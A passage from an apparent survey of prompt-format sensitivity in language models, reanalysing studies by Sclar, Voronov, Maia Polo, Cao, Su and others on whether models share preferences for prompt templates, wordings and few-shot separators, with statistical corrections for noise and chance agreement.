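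Three students checked the judge by marking, for each benchmark, one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's overall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less so on NarrativeQA (0.67).

The templates still affected the students' marks on individual questions. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of questions got the same mark under all 12 templates, compared with 52% on GPQA Diamond. Agreement between templates, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.67 to 0.79 across the six benchmarks. For right-or-wrong marks, kappa is close to *q*. If format studies have similar values of *q*, the simple standard error overstates their noise considerably.

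*Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on measuring what AI systems recommend, comments on these findings in passing. It accepts that scoring can cause some of the sensitivity, but argues against treating all variation as an artifact or assuming the judge makes no errors. A judge has its own prompt, so its verdicts may also depend on how that prompt is written.

*Brittlebench* provides some evidence of how much formatting matters when models write their answers. One of its tests, which is similar to a format change, surrounds the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst such padding lowered accuracy by 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.8 for GPT-5 and 21.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Picking the worst of several noisy scores exaggerates the drop, and Llama may have lost some points by failing to give its answer as a letter. Still,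 formatting probably has a real effect on some models under a good scoring rule, and a small effect on the strongest.

### A test without questions or scores

If noise and scoring caused all the disagreement, a measure that avoids both should show no model-by-format interaction. This interaction is the part of a format's effect that differs from model to model, after removing the averages for each model and each format. In the single-author preprint *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (August 2026), Vera Zúñiga looked for something similar with a measure that involves no task.

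Vera Zúñiga ran each model from 96 starting pairs of random tokens. At each step, the model picked the most probable next token and the two-token window moved forward by one. Some runs reached a fixed point, where the model produces the same token forever, while others cycled or wandered. Zúñiga recorded the share that ended in a fixed point. The procedure has no correct answer and no parser, and the model always picks the same token from the same context.

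The next step was to put a nine-token prefix, taken from a table of contents, before the window at every step:

| Model | Share without prefix | Share with prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-1B-Base | 0.214 | 0.979 |
| Minerva-3B-base | 0.328 | 1.000 |
| Pythia-410M-deduped | 0.427 | 0.016 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 0.510 | 0.000 |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 0.562 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.573 | 0.005 |

The same text moved two models almost to one extreme and four almost to the other. The measure has some sampling error because the starting pairs are random, but with 96 pairs the standard error is at most 0.051, well below the smallest shift in the table, 0.41.

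A model's starting share does not seem to determine whether a prefix raises or lowers it. The two models that rose did have the lowest shares to begin with, but a second prefix raised Qwen1.5-1.8B to 0.979 and left SmolLM-1.7B at 0.000, although those two had started close together. Vera Zúñiga also tried to explain the effect by the prefix's length, whether it was prose or markup, and the type of model, but each explanation failed when the experiment covered more cases.

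This measure is very different from accuracy. A larger share of fixed points is neither better nor worse, so the models have no preferences in the sense used for formats. The prefixes differ in content as well as layout, and all six models are small. The fixed points exist only because the models are given so little text. With a window of 16 tokens, they disappeared completely in four of the six models. Instruction tuning raised one model's score on a test of following instructions by 60.5 points but didn't change how Vera Zúñiga's method classified it, so the measure can miss large changes in a model's abilities.

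The experiment shows that the same text can push models in opposite directions even when there are no test questions to sample and no answers to score. Finding out how much of the disagreement over prompt formats comes from opposite effects of this kind would require accuracies for the same formats on several models, measured on separate halves of the test questions and under more than one scoring rule.

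## Experiments that find weak agreement between models

Four studies from 2023 and 2024 compared how several models rank the same prompts, and all concluded that the models agree little. Sclar and colleagues and Maia Polo and colleagues changed only the format. Voronov and colleagues changed the separators and the short phrases around the text. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, paraphrased whole requests, so their results bear on format only indirectly.

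| | What varied | Models | Prompts ranked | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | Format | Three pairs, 7B and 13B | 10 formats on each of 53 tasks | 56% to 61% of format pairs in the same order |
| Voronov and colleagues | Format and phrasing | 19 base models, 1B to 70B | 30 templates on each of 4 datasets | IoU of the top ten above 0.5 for only a few pairs |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Format | 15 open models | 100 templates on each of 57 subjects | No high Kendall's W in any subject |
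| Cao and colleagues | Wording | 7 chat models | 11 wordings of each of about 100 requests | Kendall's W of 0.24 |

Chance alone produces some agreement and noise hides some, so these results can't be compared as they stand.

### Agreement between pairs of models

The table converts Sclar and colleagues' figures for order preservation into Kendall's tau. It then gives the correlation between the two models' accuracies that would produce that tau if accuracies follow a normal distribution. The last column corrects this correlation for noise, using the reliability of 0.78 that LLaMA-2-7B would have on a typical task with 1,000 questions.

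| Models | Same order | Tau | Correlation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B | 55.91% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B | 57.46% | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct | 61.11% | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

The correction is probably a little too strong, because part of the error cancels between formats. For a typical task, the true correlation should therefore lie between the last two columns. LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, which come from different developers, would then share about a fifth to a quarter of their format variation. Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version would share between a third and a little under half.

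If these percentages come from the main experiment, which tested ten formats on each of 53 tasks, the standard error for two unrelated models is about 1.7 points, and even the lowest percentage is more than three standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. But the true standard error is larger, because some of the tasks use the same underlying dataset and the formats share parts. If it were twice as large, chance could explain the result for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, but would still be unlikely to explain the result for the two Falcon models.

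Sclar and colleagues conclude that one model's results may not carry over to another, and they treat this as equivalent to saying that no format is inherently good or bad. The two claims are different, and their data support the first. The better of two formats for LLaMA-2-7B is also the better one for Falcon-7B only 56% of the time, so testing formats on one model to choose a format for the other is hardly worth the effort.

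The second claim goes further than the data. Suppose two models order 12% of format pairs the same way for some shared reason and agree on half of the rest by chance. They would agree on 56% of pairs overall, but a few formats could still be bad for both models, which an average over all pairs can't rule out.

### The ten best templates

Voronov and colleagues tested many more models. They used 19 base models from eight families, including OPT, BLOOM, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2. Each model classified film reviews by sentiment (SST-2), encyclopedia entries by type (DBPedia), news by topic (AGNews) and questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC). All models received the same two solved examples, and the label with the highest probability counted as the answer. The study drew 30 templates at random from the 216 possible for SST-2 and the 168 possible for each of the other datasets.

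On every dataset, only a few model pairs had an IoU above 0.5, even when both models came from the same family. Voronov and colleagues find the low agreement within families especially worrying, since those models share an architecture and training data.

Nineteen models make 171 pairs per dataset. If the models were unrelated, about one pair would exceed 0.5 by chance, so "a few" may be more than chance predicts. The count also leaves out pairs that share five or six templates, even though that overlap is more than expected by chance.

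The Spearman correlations suggest that the models' full rankings are somewhat related, even if their top tens overlap little. Voronov and colleagues describe the correlations as higher than the IoU values, though far from perfect on SST-2 and TREC. If the models were unrelated, the correlations would be lower than the IoU values, because the correlations would average 0 and the IoU about 0.21.

A shortage of test questions probably doesn't explain the disagreement on SST-2. Falcon 40B's accuracy there had a standard deviation of 17 points across templates and sets of examples, far more than the sampling error of any reasonably large test. But many templates near the top of the ranking are almost tied, so small errors can easily change which ones make the top ten.

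It also helps to know how well a model agrees with itself. Voronov and colleagues compared three ways of getting a label from the same model. The direct method takes the most probable label. Calibration first measures which labels the model favours when the input is an empty placeholder, and then corrects for that. The channel method reverses the question and takes the label that makes the input text most probable. For each model, they calculated the IoU between the ten best templates under one method and the ten best under another, and averaged it over the 19 models:

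| | Range over the three pairs of methods |
|---|---|
| DBPedia | 0.45 to 0.54 |
| SST-2 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| AGNews | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| TREC | 0.23 to 0.31 |

On TREC, few of a model's best templates remain the best when the method changes. On AGNews, adding solved examples could also change which templates came out best. Each ranking therefore depends on the model, the set of examples and the method. Low overlap between two models is less surprising given that a single model's best templates can also overlap little when its settings change slightly.

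Voronov and colleagues found no part of a template, such as a phrase or separator, that helped every model. On SST-2, templates that used the phrase "It was {}" for the answer did best for Llama 2 70B, but the same phrase was among the worst for Falcon 40B. The parts also interact. Falcon 40B's best template contained "sentiment: {}", which was one of its worst answer phrases on average.

Sclar and colleagues saw something similar within a single model when they tested LLaMA-2-7B with 500 formats on each of 31 tasks. They looked for cases where the accuracies for two values of one feature, such as upper and lower case, hardly overlapped. The separator after a label produced such a difference on 22% of tasks and the numbering style on 10%, but casing never did. Because they found so few simple rules like "always use a colon" for one model, few could carry over to another.

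### Agreement across a group of models

Cao and colleagues used ordinary chatbot requests rather than tasks with an answer key. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and corrected them. Seven models (ChatGPT, three sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Gemma, and Mistral 7B) answered each original request and its ten paraphrases. GPT-4 Turbo compared each reply with a reply of its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's reply was better.

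The choice of wording seemed to matter a lot. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.2%, but it scored 54.9% with the best wording for each request and 9.4% with the worst. Part of that gap must be noise, since the best and worst are the extremes of eleven noisy scores.

To see whether the models preferred the same wordings, Cao and colleagues calculated Kendall's W for each request and averaged it across requests. They call values from 0.3 to 0.5 moderate agreement, but three models with unrelated preferences would average 0.33. The last column of the table below converts W into the average Spearman correlation between pairs of models.

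| | Models | W | W by chance | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | 3 | 0.443 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Gemma (2B, 7B) | 2 | 0.548 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Llama, Gemma and Mistral at about 7B | 3 | 0.401 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| All seven | 7 | 0.238 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Cao and colleagues conclude from the W values that models of the same family agree moderately and that all the models together agree much less. The correlations between models, however, are hardly lower across all the models than within families. Gemma has the highest W because it has the fewest models, which the paper also suggests as a possible reason. Its two models agree no better than the seven do on average. The correlation between models from different families works out at about 0.10, so only the Llama 2 models stand out, and only slightly.

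A correlation of 0.11 is tiny, but it isn't chance. If the seven models' preferences were unrelated, the average over roughly 95 requests would almost always lie within 0.02 of zero. The true agreement is probably higher, because each ranking depends on replies to a single request and must be very noisy. But the agreement might come from small differences in meaning, since a paraphrase that happens to ask for a little more detail might get better replies from every model.

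The same study also found that these rankings are hard to predict from the model itself. Cao and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from Llama-2-7B-chat's internal activations, which of two wordings would lead to the better reply, and it was right about half the time. They also showed models two wordings and asked which would help them answer better. Llama-2-70B-chat picked the right one in 53% of all pairs, and in 59% when choosing between its best and worst wordings. If a model's own activations hardly predict its ranking, we shouldn't expect another model's results to predict it much better.

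Maia Polo and colleagues made the largest comparison in which only the format varied. They generated the templates with Sclar and colleagues' approach and tested models including versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. The researchers found no coherent preferences across models, and the models' rankings of the templates did not agree strongly in any of the 57 MMLU subjects.

"Not strongly" could still mean a fair amount of agreement. With 15 models, a W of 0.3 would look low but correspond to an average correlation of 0.25 between pairs of models, which is about the correlation between LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B after correction for noise.

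Noise is also a serious problem, because subjects average only about 250 questions. For most models, the best and worst formats within a subject differed by around 10 points. The best and worst of 100 normally distributed values lie about five standard deviations apart, so the formats' accuracies had a standard deviation of roughly 2 points. For a model with 65% accuracy, the simple standard error on 250 questions is 3 points. Most of this error must have cancelled between formats, or their accuracies would have varied more.

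Suppose the correlation *q* between answering correctly with one format and with another is 0.75. The remaining noise would still account for more than half of the measured variance, so the reliability would be about 0.43. Fifteen models with identical preferences would then reach a W of only about 0.47. A low W within a single subject is therefore weak evidence that the models' preferences differ.

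Maia Polo and colleagues also calculated W within each model, using the 57 subjects as rankers. Gemma-7B-it had the highest W, 0.45, which makes the average correlation between two subjects 0.44. Since every subject has its own questions, sampling noise can't produce this agreement, so Gemma-7B-it must have had real preferences that held from one subject to the next. Every other model had a notably lower W, because its preferences were weaker, varied with the subject or were hidden by noise.

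A better test for shared preferences would average each format's accuracy over all 57 subjects before comparing models. With about 14,000 questions, the simple standard error falls to 0.4 points. But averaging also shrinks the differences between formats, and Maia Polo and colleagues describe the spread over all of MMLU as relatively small, so the ranking might still be unreliable. They have published their data, so anyone could run this test.

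### Do models agree more about what fails?

Sampling noise is one reason to expect models to agree more about bad prompts than about good ones. Good formats often score almost the same, so noise easily changes their order, while a format that scores 30 points lower will do badly on almost any sample of questions.

Cao and colleagues looked for wordings that were the worst for every model in a group and found very few, partly because the condition is strict. With eleven wordings, two models with unrelated preferences would share a worst wording in 1 of 11 cases, and three models would do so in 1 of 121.

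| | Same worst wording | By chance | Shared among the worst two | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 models | 13% | 9% | under 20% | 18% |
| Llama 2, 3 models | 2% | 0.8% | under 10% | 3% |
| All 7 models | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

On about 100 requests, this means 13 matches where we would expect 9 by chance, and two where we would expect one. Neither difference is large enough to count as evidence of agreement. Cao and colleagues are right that the worst wording is mostly specific to the model, but in the same data, the models agree about as little on the rankings as a whole. They didn't calculate the overlap of the best wordings, so we can't compare agreement on the best and worst wordings.

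They also checked whether models are sensitive to the same requests. They called a request sensitive for a model if the model's best and worst scores on it differed by more than a threshold, then compared the seven models' lists of sensitive requests. The average IoU between two models' lists was below 0.2, and it fell further as they raised the threshold. They take this to mean that the most sensitive requests are often unique to one model. But a higher threshold leaves fewer requests on each list, and shorter lists overlap less by chance. If two models each had a random 20% of the requests on their lists, the IoU would be about 0.11.

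For formats, there is a little evidence from Sclar and colleagues, who searched 320 formats per task for the best and worst with LLaMA-2-70B and GPT-3.5. They list the results for each task, and two of them show how mixed the picture is. Accuracy is in brackets:

| | | LLaMA-2-70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| task1186 | Best | `SYSTEM REFERENCE : {}. ORIGINAL REFERENCE : {}. ANSWER : {}` (0.56) | `system reference : {} , original reference : {} , answer : {}` (0.53) |
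| | Worst | `System Reference: {}\nOriginal Reference: {}\nAnswer: {}` (0.51) | `System Reference: {}\nOriginal Reference: {}\nAnswer: {}` (0.51) |
| task133 | Best | `Sentence:{} \nReason:{} \nQuestion:{} \nAnswer:{}` (0.71) | `Sentence::{} Reason::{} Question::{} Answer::{}` (0.69) |
| | Worst | `Sentence:: {}\n Reason:: {}\n Question:: {}\n Answer:: {}` (0.59) | `Sentence - {}; \nReason - {}; \nQuestion - {}; \nAnswer - {}` (0.64) |

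On task1186, both models have the same worst format, and both do best with a space before the colon. But the gaps between the best and worst formats are only 5 and 2 points, so the agreement may be a coincidence. On task133, double colons appear in LLaMA's worst format and in GPT-3.5's best one, although the spacing and line breaks also differ. On task069, a story-completion task with larger gaps, both models do best with capitals and colons, and both do worst with formats in which the labels "Beginning", "Ending" and "Answer" have no colon.

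LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy also varied widely with the prompt format on task280, from 0.84 to 0.04. This is the stereotype task on which LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy fell to 0.043. The 70B model's worst format had "PASSAGE" in capitals, whereas the 7B model failed with a lower-case label. So both models can fail almost completely on this task, but not necessarily because of the same format.

Comparing only the single best and worst formats is a poor test. Which of the 320 formats rank first and last depends heavily on luck, and Sclar and colleagues scored LLaMA by option ranking but GPT-3.5 by exact prefix matching. A proper comparison would calculate the overlap of both the top ten and the bottom ten formats, using the same models and scoring rule. Voronov and colleagues have published all their evaluations, so their results could be used for this. Their Spearman correlations, which shared failures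 can raise, were higher than the overlaps. This fits the idea that models agree more about which formats fail than about which work best, but the two measures also have different values expected by chance, which could produce the same pattern.

### When a new format changes which model wins

Sclar and colleagues also measured how often changing the format reverses which of two models does better. They took cases in which one model beat another by at least 2 points with one format, then gave both models a different format and checked whether the loser won by at least 2 points. The probability of this was 0.141 when comparing LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B, and 0.140 when comparing LLaMA-2-7B with Falcon-7B. The calculation covers 53 tasks, with one and with five solved examples.

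Many of these reversals are too large to be noise. Sclar and colleagues used a McNemar test to compare each pair of models on the same questions under each format. Both the original lead and the opposite lead were statistically significant in 76% of the reversals between the two LLaMA models and in 47% of those between LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. So reversals that are significant in both directions occur in about 11% of cases for the first pair and 7% for the second.

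A reversal in two models' ranking proves that the format affected them differently, but not that they prefer different formats. For example, one model might score 0.80 with Format 1 and 0.60 with Format 2, while a steadier one scores 0.72 and 0.70. Both do better with Format 1, yet the first model leads by 8 points with Format 1 and trails by 10 with Format 2. Reversals therefore reflect unequal sensitivity to format as well as different preferences, and a leaderboard's order could change with the format even if the formats ranked in the same order for every model.

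How often the top-ranked model changes also depends on how close the models' scores are and how broad the test is. Maia Polo and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first among their 15 models on MMLU as a whole with every template, but scores on individual subjects were much less consistent.

Another experiment tested 100 versions of the instructions given to a judge, GPT-4o-mini, which scored the replies of four models of similar ability. Some versions raised the scores of all four models and others lowered them, but the ranking still changed in 36% of the versions. The four models' own prompts stayed the same, so the changes in ranking came entirely from the scoring.

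### Doing without a transferable prompt

If a prompt's success with one model poorly predicts its success with another, you can test prompts again for every model or avoid relying on a single prompt. Voronov and colleagues tried the second approach with a template ensemble. They gave the model the same question in five random templates, averaged each label's probability and chose the label with the highest average. On SST-2, this raised Falcon 40B's mean accuracy from 0.79 to 0.93 and cut its standard deviation from 0.17 to 0.01. On TREC, Llama 2 70B's mean accuracy rose only from 0.41 to 0.42, and its standard deviation went up slightly. An ensemble of five also needs five times as much computation as a single template.

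Cao and colleagues did much the same for free text by averaging the model's next-word probabilities over all eleven wordings, which produces one reply instead of eleven. For Llama-2-70B-chat, that reply scored 31.4%, slightly above the average of 29.2% and far above the 9.4% for the worst wordings. For the 13B model, it scored 17.3%, well below the average of 24.0%. When the models rewrote the requests to suit themselves, the average scores of the three Llama models fell by 10 to 14 points.

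### Old models and new ones

All of these results come from models released between 2021 and 2024. The only evidence from a model as recent as Llama 3 comes from Maia Polo and colleagues, who neither report strong agreement nor rule out moderate agreement. Voronov and colleagues found that two instruction-tuned models from 2024 were also sensitive to templates, but they compared the ten best templates only across base models, the newest of which date from 2023.

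Repeating these experiments on stronger models will require larger tests. In the study by Seleznyov and colleagues, GPT-4.1's average spread was 3.2 points, which implies a standard deviation between formats of about one point. At its accuracy of 0.624, the simple standard error on 1,000 questions is 1.5 points. Even if half of the noise variance cancelled between formats, the remaining noise would be about as large as the entire measured variation, so two such models could have identical preferences and appear to share none.

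## Experiments that find shared preferences

Several studies have found that a prompt chosen with one model also works well with others. In *S2LPP*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) experimented with 14 models and report that a small model can choose good prompts for a larger one. The prompts they compared differ in wording, not in format.

### A small model that chooses for a large one

Most of their test questions ask for facts, grouped by relation. A relation is a type of fact, such as a person's place of birth. For each relation, the procedure has three steps:

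1. ChatGPT writes ten versions of the question, such as "What is the birthplace of [X]?"
2. The small model answers 100 development questions with each version, and the version with the highest accuracy wins. An answer counts as correct if it contains the expected name.
3. The large model answers the remaining questions with the winning version.

The large model was always GPT-3.5, so the results show how many of the 14 models can choose a prompt for GPT-3.5, but not how well prompts transfer between any two of the 14. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent when LLaMA-2-7B chose the prompt. Google-RE has three relations and T-REX has 41, while the Levy/Holt questions are about whether one statement follows from another. The average over all ten candidates is the expected accuracy of a prompt chosen at random.

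| | Google-RE | T-REX | Levy/Holt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average candidate | 17.1 | 61.9 | 57.0 |
| First candidate ChatGPT wrote | 19.3 | 64.6 | 55.0 |
| Chosen by LLaMA-2-7B | 26.1 | 67.6 | 58.7 |
| Chosen by GPT-3.5 itself | 27.8 | 71.3 | 64.0 |
| Transfer score | 84 | 61 | 25 |

On Google-RE, the small model's choice was nearly as good as GPT-3.5's own. On Levy/Holt, it scored less than two points above a random choice and more than five points below GPT-3.5's own.

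Cheng and colleagues summarise these results with a recovery rate, which is the accuracy of the chosen prompt divided by that of the best one. The rate is between 92% and 95% on the three datasets. But an average candidate prompt would already score 87% on T-REX and 89% on Levy/Holt, so the rate makes a modest gain look larger than it is.

They also counted how often each model had the same best question as GPT-3.5:

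| | Google-RE, of 3 | T-REX, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3 | 29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 3 | 31 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3 | 32 |
| Vicuna-13B | 3 | 36 |
| Vicuna-33B | 1 | 28 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 1 | 25 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 1 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 2 | 32 |

Every model in the table had the same best question as GPT-3.5 on at least 25 of the 41 relations. If each of the ten candidates were equally likely to be best, chance alone would produce about four matches. But ChatGPT's first question was best on 16 relations for GPT-3.5 and on 16 for LLaMA-2-7B, though not always the same ones. Two unrelated models with best questions distributed like theirs would match about ten times. That baseline is strict, since doing best with the most obvious question is itself something the models share.

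The two smaller LLaMA-2 models had the same best question on 33 of the 41 T-REX relations, and the two smaller Vicuna models did on 37. Cheng and colleagues write that model size made no difference to the best question within a family on Google-RE, except for LLaMA-2-70B on place of birth. Their counts contradict this for Vicuna. The 7B and 13B models match GPT-3.5 on all three relations, but the 33B model matches it on only one, so the 33B model must differ from the smaller models on the other two relations.

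The models are also not fully independent of one another. DeepSeek built its 8B and 70B versions of R1 on Llama models. Vicuna is a LLaMA model further trained on conversations that people had with ChatGPT, which may explain why a Vicuna model has the most matches with GPT-3.5.

A bigger problem is that some of the ten questions ask for different things. The candidates for place of birth include "What is the birth country of [X]?" and "What is the hometown of [X]?", and those for date of birth include one that asks only for the year and one that asks only for the day and month. If the expected answer is a city, any competent model will score badly when asked for the country. Models will then agree on which questions work worse for reasons unrelated to phrasing, which can't happen when only the format varies.

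That explanation can't account for why both LLaMA-3 models did best with "Where did [X] come into the world?", when "Where was [X] born?" is a plainer way to ask for the same fact. The two sizes of the model seem to share a real preference for that phrasing.

### Two earlier results

Before chat models became common, two studies took prompts from one model and tried them on another, and found that the prompts usually helped the second model too. Both studies used models that are now outdated, and neither tested the effect of format separately from the rest of the prompt.

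Sorensen and colleagues tested eight models from 2019 to 2021, ranging from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Their 20 templates per dataset varied wording and layout at the same time. They averaged the transfer score over eight datasets for each combination of a model that chose the template and a model that answered with it. Only one of the 64 averages was negative.

Eight of the 64 combinations seem to pair a model with itself, leaving 56 transfers between different models. The count appears in a discussion of templates chosen by mutual information, and a failed transfer of such a template needn't reflect a difference between the models. A successful transfer is still evidence of a shared preference, because a template that made one model's answers more informative also raised another's accuracy.

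If the models had nothing in common, about half of the 56 averages should have been negative, so there was clearly some transfer, but it could have been weak. Suppose that the accuracies follow a normal distribution and that the first model's scores for the 20 templates correlate at 0.35 with the second model's accuracies. The transfer score would then average about 35. It would vary by about 50 points either way on a single dataset but by about 18 when averaged over eight, so only one or two of the 56 averages would be negative. A correlation of 0.35 is within the range that Sclar and colleagues' data imply after correction for noise, and they described the agreement as weak.

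In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) studied how well one can choose a prompt using only a few solved examples. They tested nine models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 series, including a small one trained to imitate GPT-2. The models completed factual sentences for 41 relations, each with an average of 12 differently worded prompts. Some prompts were written by hand, and others were machine paraphrases or came from sentences in Wikipedia.

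Prompts that the researchers chose for their accuracy on the test set carried over reasonably well to models of similar size. The test used about 120 questions per relation. If all the models answered the same questions, a prompt that happened to suit those questions would have scored well on several models, making the transfer look stronger than it was.

The prompts transferred less well when the researchers chose them using five examples. One method, cross-validation, puts four examples in the prompt and measures the probability the model gives to the correct answer for the fifth, then repeats this for each example. A second method, based on minimum description length, has the model predict the examples one at a time, adding each to the prompt after it is predicted. Cross-validated prompts transferred worse than those chosen by test accuracy. Prompts from the second method did about equally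 well on models of many sizes.

These choices were poor even for the model used to make them. Their improvement over an average prompt was only 20% to 40% of the best prompt's improvement. With GPT-3 175B, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. The weaker transfer is therefore poor evidence about whether models have different preferences, because the chosen prompts had little advantage to begin with. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) finds the same weakness in a more recent setting, where prompt rankings change substantially between small test subsets.

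### Optimised prompts in newer models

Three studies from 2026 took prompts that an automatic method had improved for one model and gave them to other models. These prompts contain advice about the task, so they differ in content as well as wording.

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers between models raised accuracy on chess puzzles, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. A weaker model's prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), a model gained an average of 3.5 points from its own prompt and 1.3 from another model's across four kinds of programming task. On two of the four, borrowed prompts slightly lowered the mean. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found an average loss of 1.4 points on a 400-question test of logical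 inference.

All three studies measure the change from a baseline prompt, whereas the transfer score measures it from the average candidate. A prompt taken from another model can beat the baseline because it contains good advice for any model, even if the two models' rankings of equivalent prompts are unrelated. The programming study is the most useful here because it separates the part of the gain that carried over, roughly a third, from the part that was specific to the model.

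### One character between examples

The best evidence on modern models comes from Su and colleagues, who tested 30 different separators between few-shot examples and changed nothing else. Despite large differences in accuracy, they recommend the same two separators, a line break (`\n`) and an exclamation mark, for every model family they tested. This suggests that the models at least perform best with the same formats.

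They published the accuracy for every separator, so it is possible to check how far the full rankings agree. These are the Spearman correlations on MMLU:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | | | |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.24 | 0.18 | | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.68 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.01 | −0.25 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The six correlations among the four open models average 0.28. Two unrelated rankings of 30 separators would usually have a correlation between −0.37 and 0.37, so the only individual correlation clearly above chance is the 0.68 between Gemma and Llama 70B.

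Test noise can't have lowered the measured agreement between models by much. On MMLU as a whole, the standard error is at most 0.4 points, while the separators' accuracies have standard deviations of 3.7 to 6.0 points, so the reliability is about 0.99. The open models were also all scored the same way, by option ranking. When two open models rank the separators differently, it is therefore because they respond differently to them.

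The exclamation mark is an exception, ranking first for three of the four open models and second for Llama 8B. The line break ranked first or second for three of the four, but 12th for Qwen, which scored 52.5% with it and 65.0% with the exclamation mark. Without these two separators, the average correlation between models falls from 0.28 to 0.16. Most of that comes from one pair, Gemma and Llama 70B, and the other five pairs average 0.07.

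The recommendation is sound for the exclamation mark but weaker for the line break. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the line break beats a typical separator by 12.2 points for Llama 8B, 7.0 for Gemma and 1.2 for Qwen. Its advantage also depends on the rest of the prompt. When Su and colleagues added a line that named the separator, Qwen's average accuracy on MMLU rose by 14 points, but the line break dropped to 27th out of 30.

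GPT-4o scored poorly with both separators, with the exclamation mark ranking 28th and the line break 25th. Its scores come from generated text, because its interface didn't give the probabilities that option ranking needs. Su and colleagues also had to rewrite the answer parser after the original failed, so the low scores could reflect replies the parser couldn't read as well as wrong answers. Over the other 28 separators, the correlation between GPT-4o and Llama 70B is 0.73, the highest for any pair of the models, even though the two were scored differently.

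GPT-4o's spread of 45.6 points is so large because of two bad separators, the question mark (33.0%) and the colon (48.9%). The others all fall between 61.0% and 78.6%, a range of 17.6 points, which is similar to the spread for Llama 8B or Llama 70B.

The same results allow a fair comparison between agreement on good formats and agreement on bad ones, which the studies in the previous section couldn't provide. On average, two open models share 4.3 of their ten best separators and 4.2 of their ten worst, compared with 3.3 for models with unrelated preferences, so there is no sign here that models agree more about bad formats. But all five models, including GPT-4o, have the question mark and the equals sign among their ten worst separators and the asterisk among their ten best. If their preferences were unrelated, only about 0.1 separators would be in all five top tens on average. The asterisk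 is therefore a reasonable choice for a user who has to pick one separator for an unknown model.

This may not hold on other tasks. On CommonsenseQA, the question mark was the worst separator for three of the open models but the third best for Qwen, although Qwen's accuracies were all within about five points of each other.

Two details in the paper need correcting. Its summary gives Qwen's lowest accuracy as 41.5%, with a hash sign, but the full results include 40.1% with a dollar sign, so Qwen's spread is 25.0 points rather than 23.5. Su and colleagues also write that changing the separator can put any model first, but among the three small models on MMLU, Llama 8B never leads. Qwen leads with 25 of the separators and Gemma with five.

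*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) also tests format alone, in models that answer questions about images. It estimates the average effect of each format choice after allowing for differences between models and datasets. Putting the option letters in double instead of single brackets lowered accuracy by 6 points, and separating the options with line breaks instead of commas raised it by 1 point. An average effect of 6 points would be unlikely if the models' preferences were unrelated, but a few models with very large losses could produce it.

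### The measure explains much of the difference

Suppose that Su and colleagues' four open models had taken part in the studies on either side of this debate. Here is what the different measures give for the same accuracies on MMLU:

| Measure | Four open models | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Spearman correlation | 0.28 | 0 |
| Kendall's W | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Mean number shared in the top ten | 4.3 | 3.3 |
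| Pairs with an IoU above 0.5 | 0 of 6 | almost 0 |
| Mean transfer score | 82 | 0 |

Three of the four models do best with the exclamation mark, and the fourth does nearly as well with it, so borrowing another model's best separator almost always works. The rest of the ranking mostly differs between models. Transfer is excellent by Sorensen and colleagues' standard, but these models have no good formats in common by the standard that Voronov and colleagues used.

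The transfer score is this high only because of that one common winner. Without the exclamation mark and the line break, the score drops to 23. The best separator for Llama 70B would then be the dollar sign, which would be the worst one for Qwen.

The choice of measure therefore explains much of the apparent conflict, at least for the separators, but it can't explain every difference. Sadrieh used nearly the same measure as Cheng and colleagues, the share of datasets on which models have the same best template. Sadrieh found that models agreed on the best template for only about 30% of datasets and on the worst for 43%, and concluded that the choice of template doesn't transfer. Cheng and colleagues found 61% to 88% agreement on T-REX. Since the measures are so similar, something else must explain the gap, and the two studies also differ in their models, tasks and numbers of candidates.

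### Larger differences between candidates

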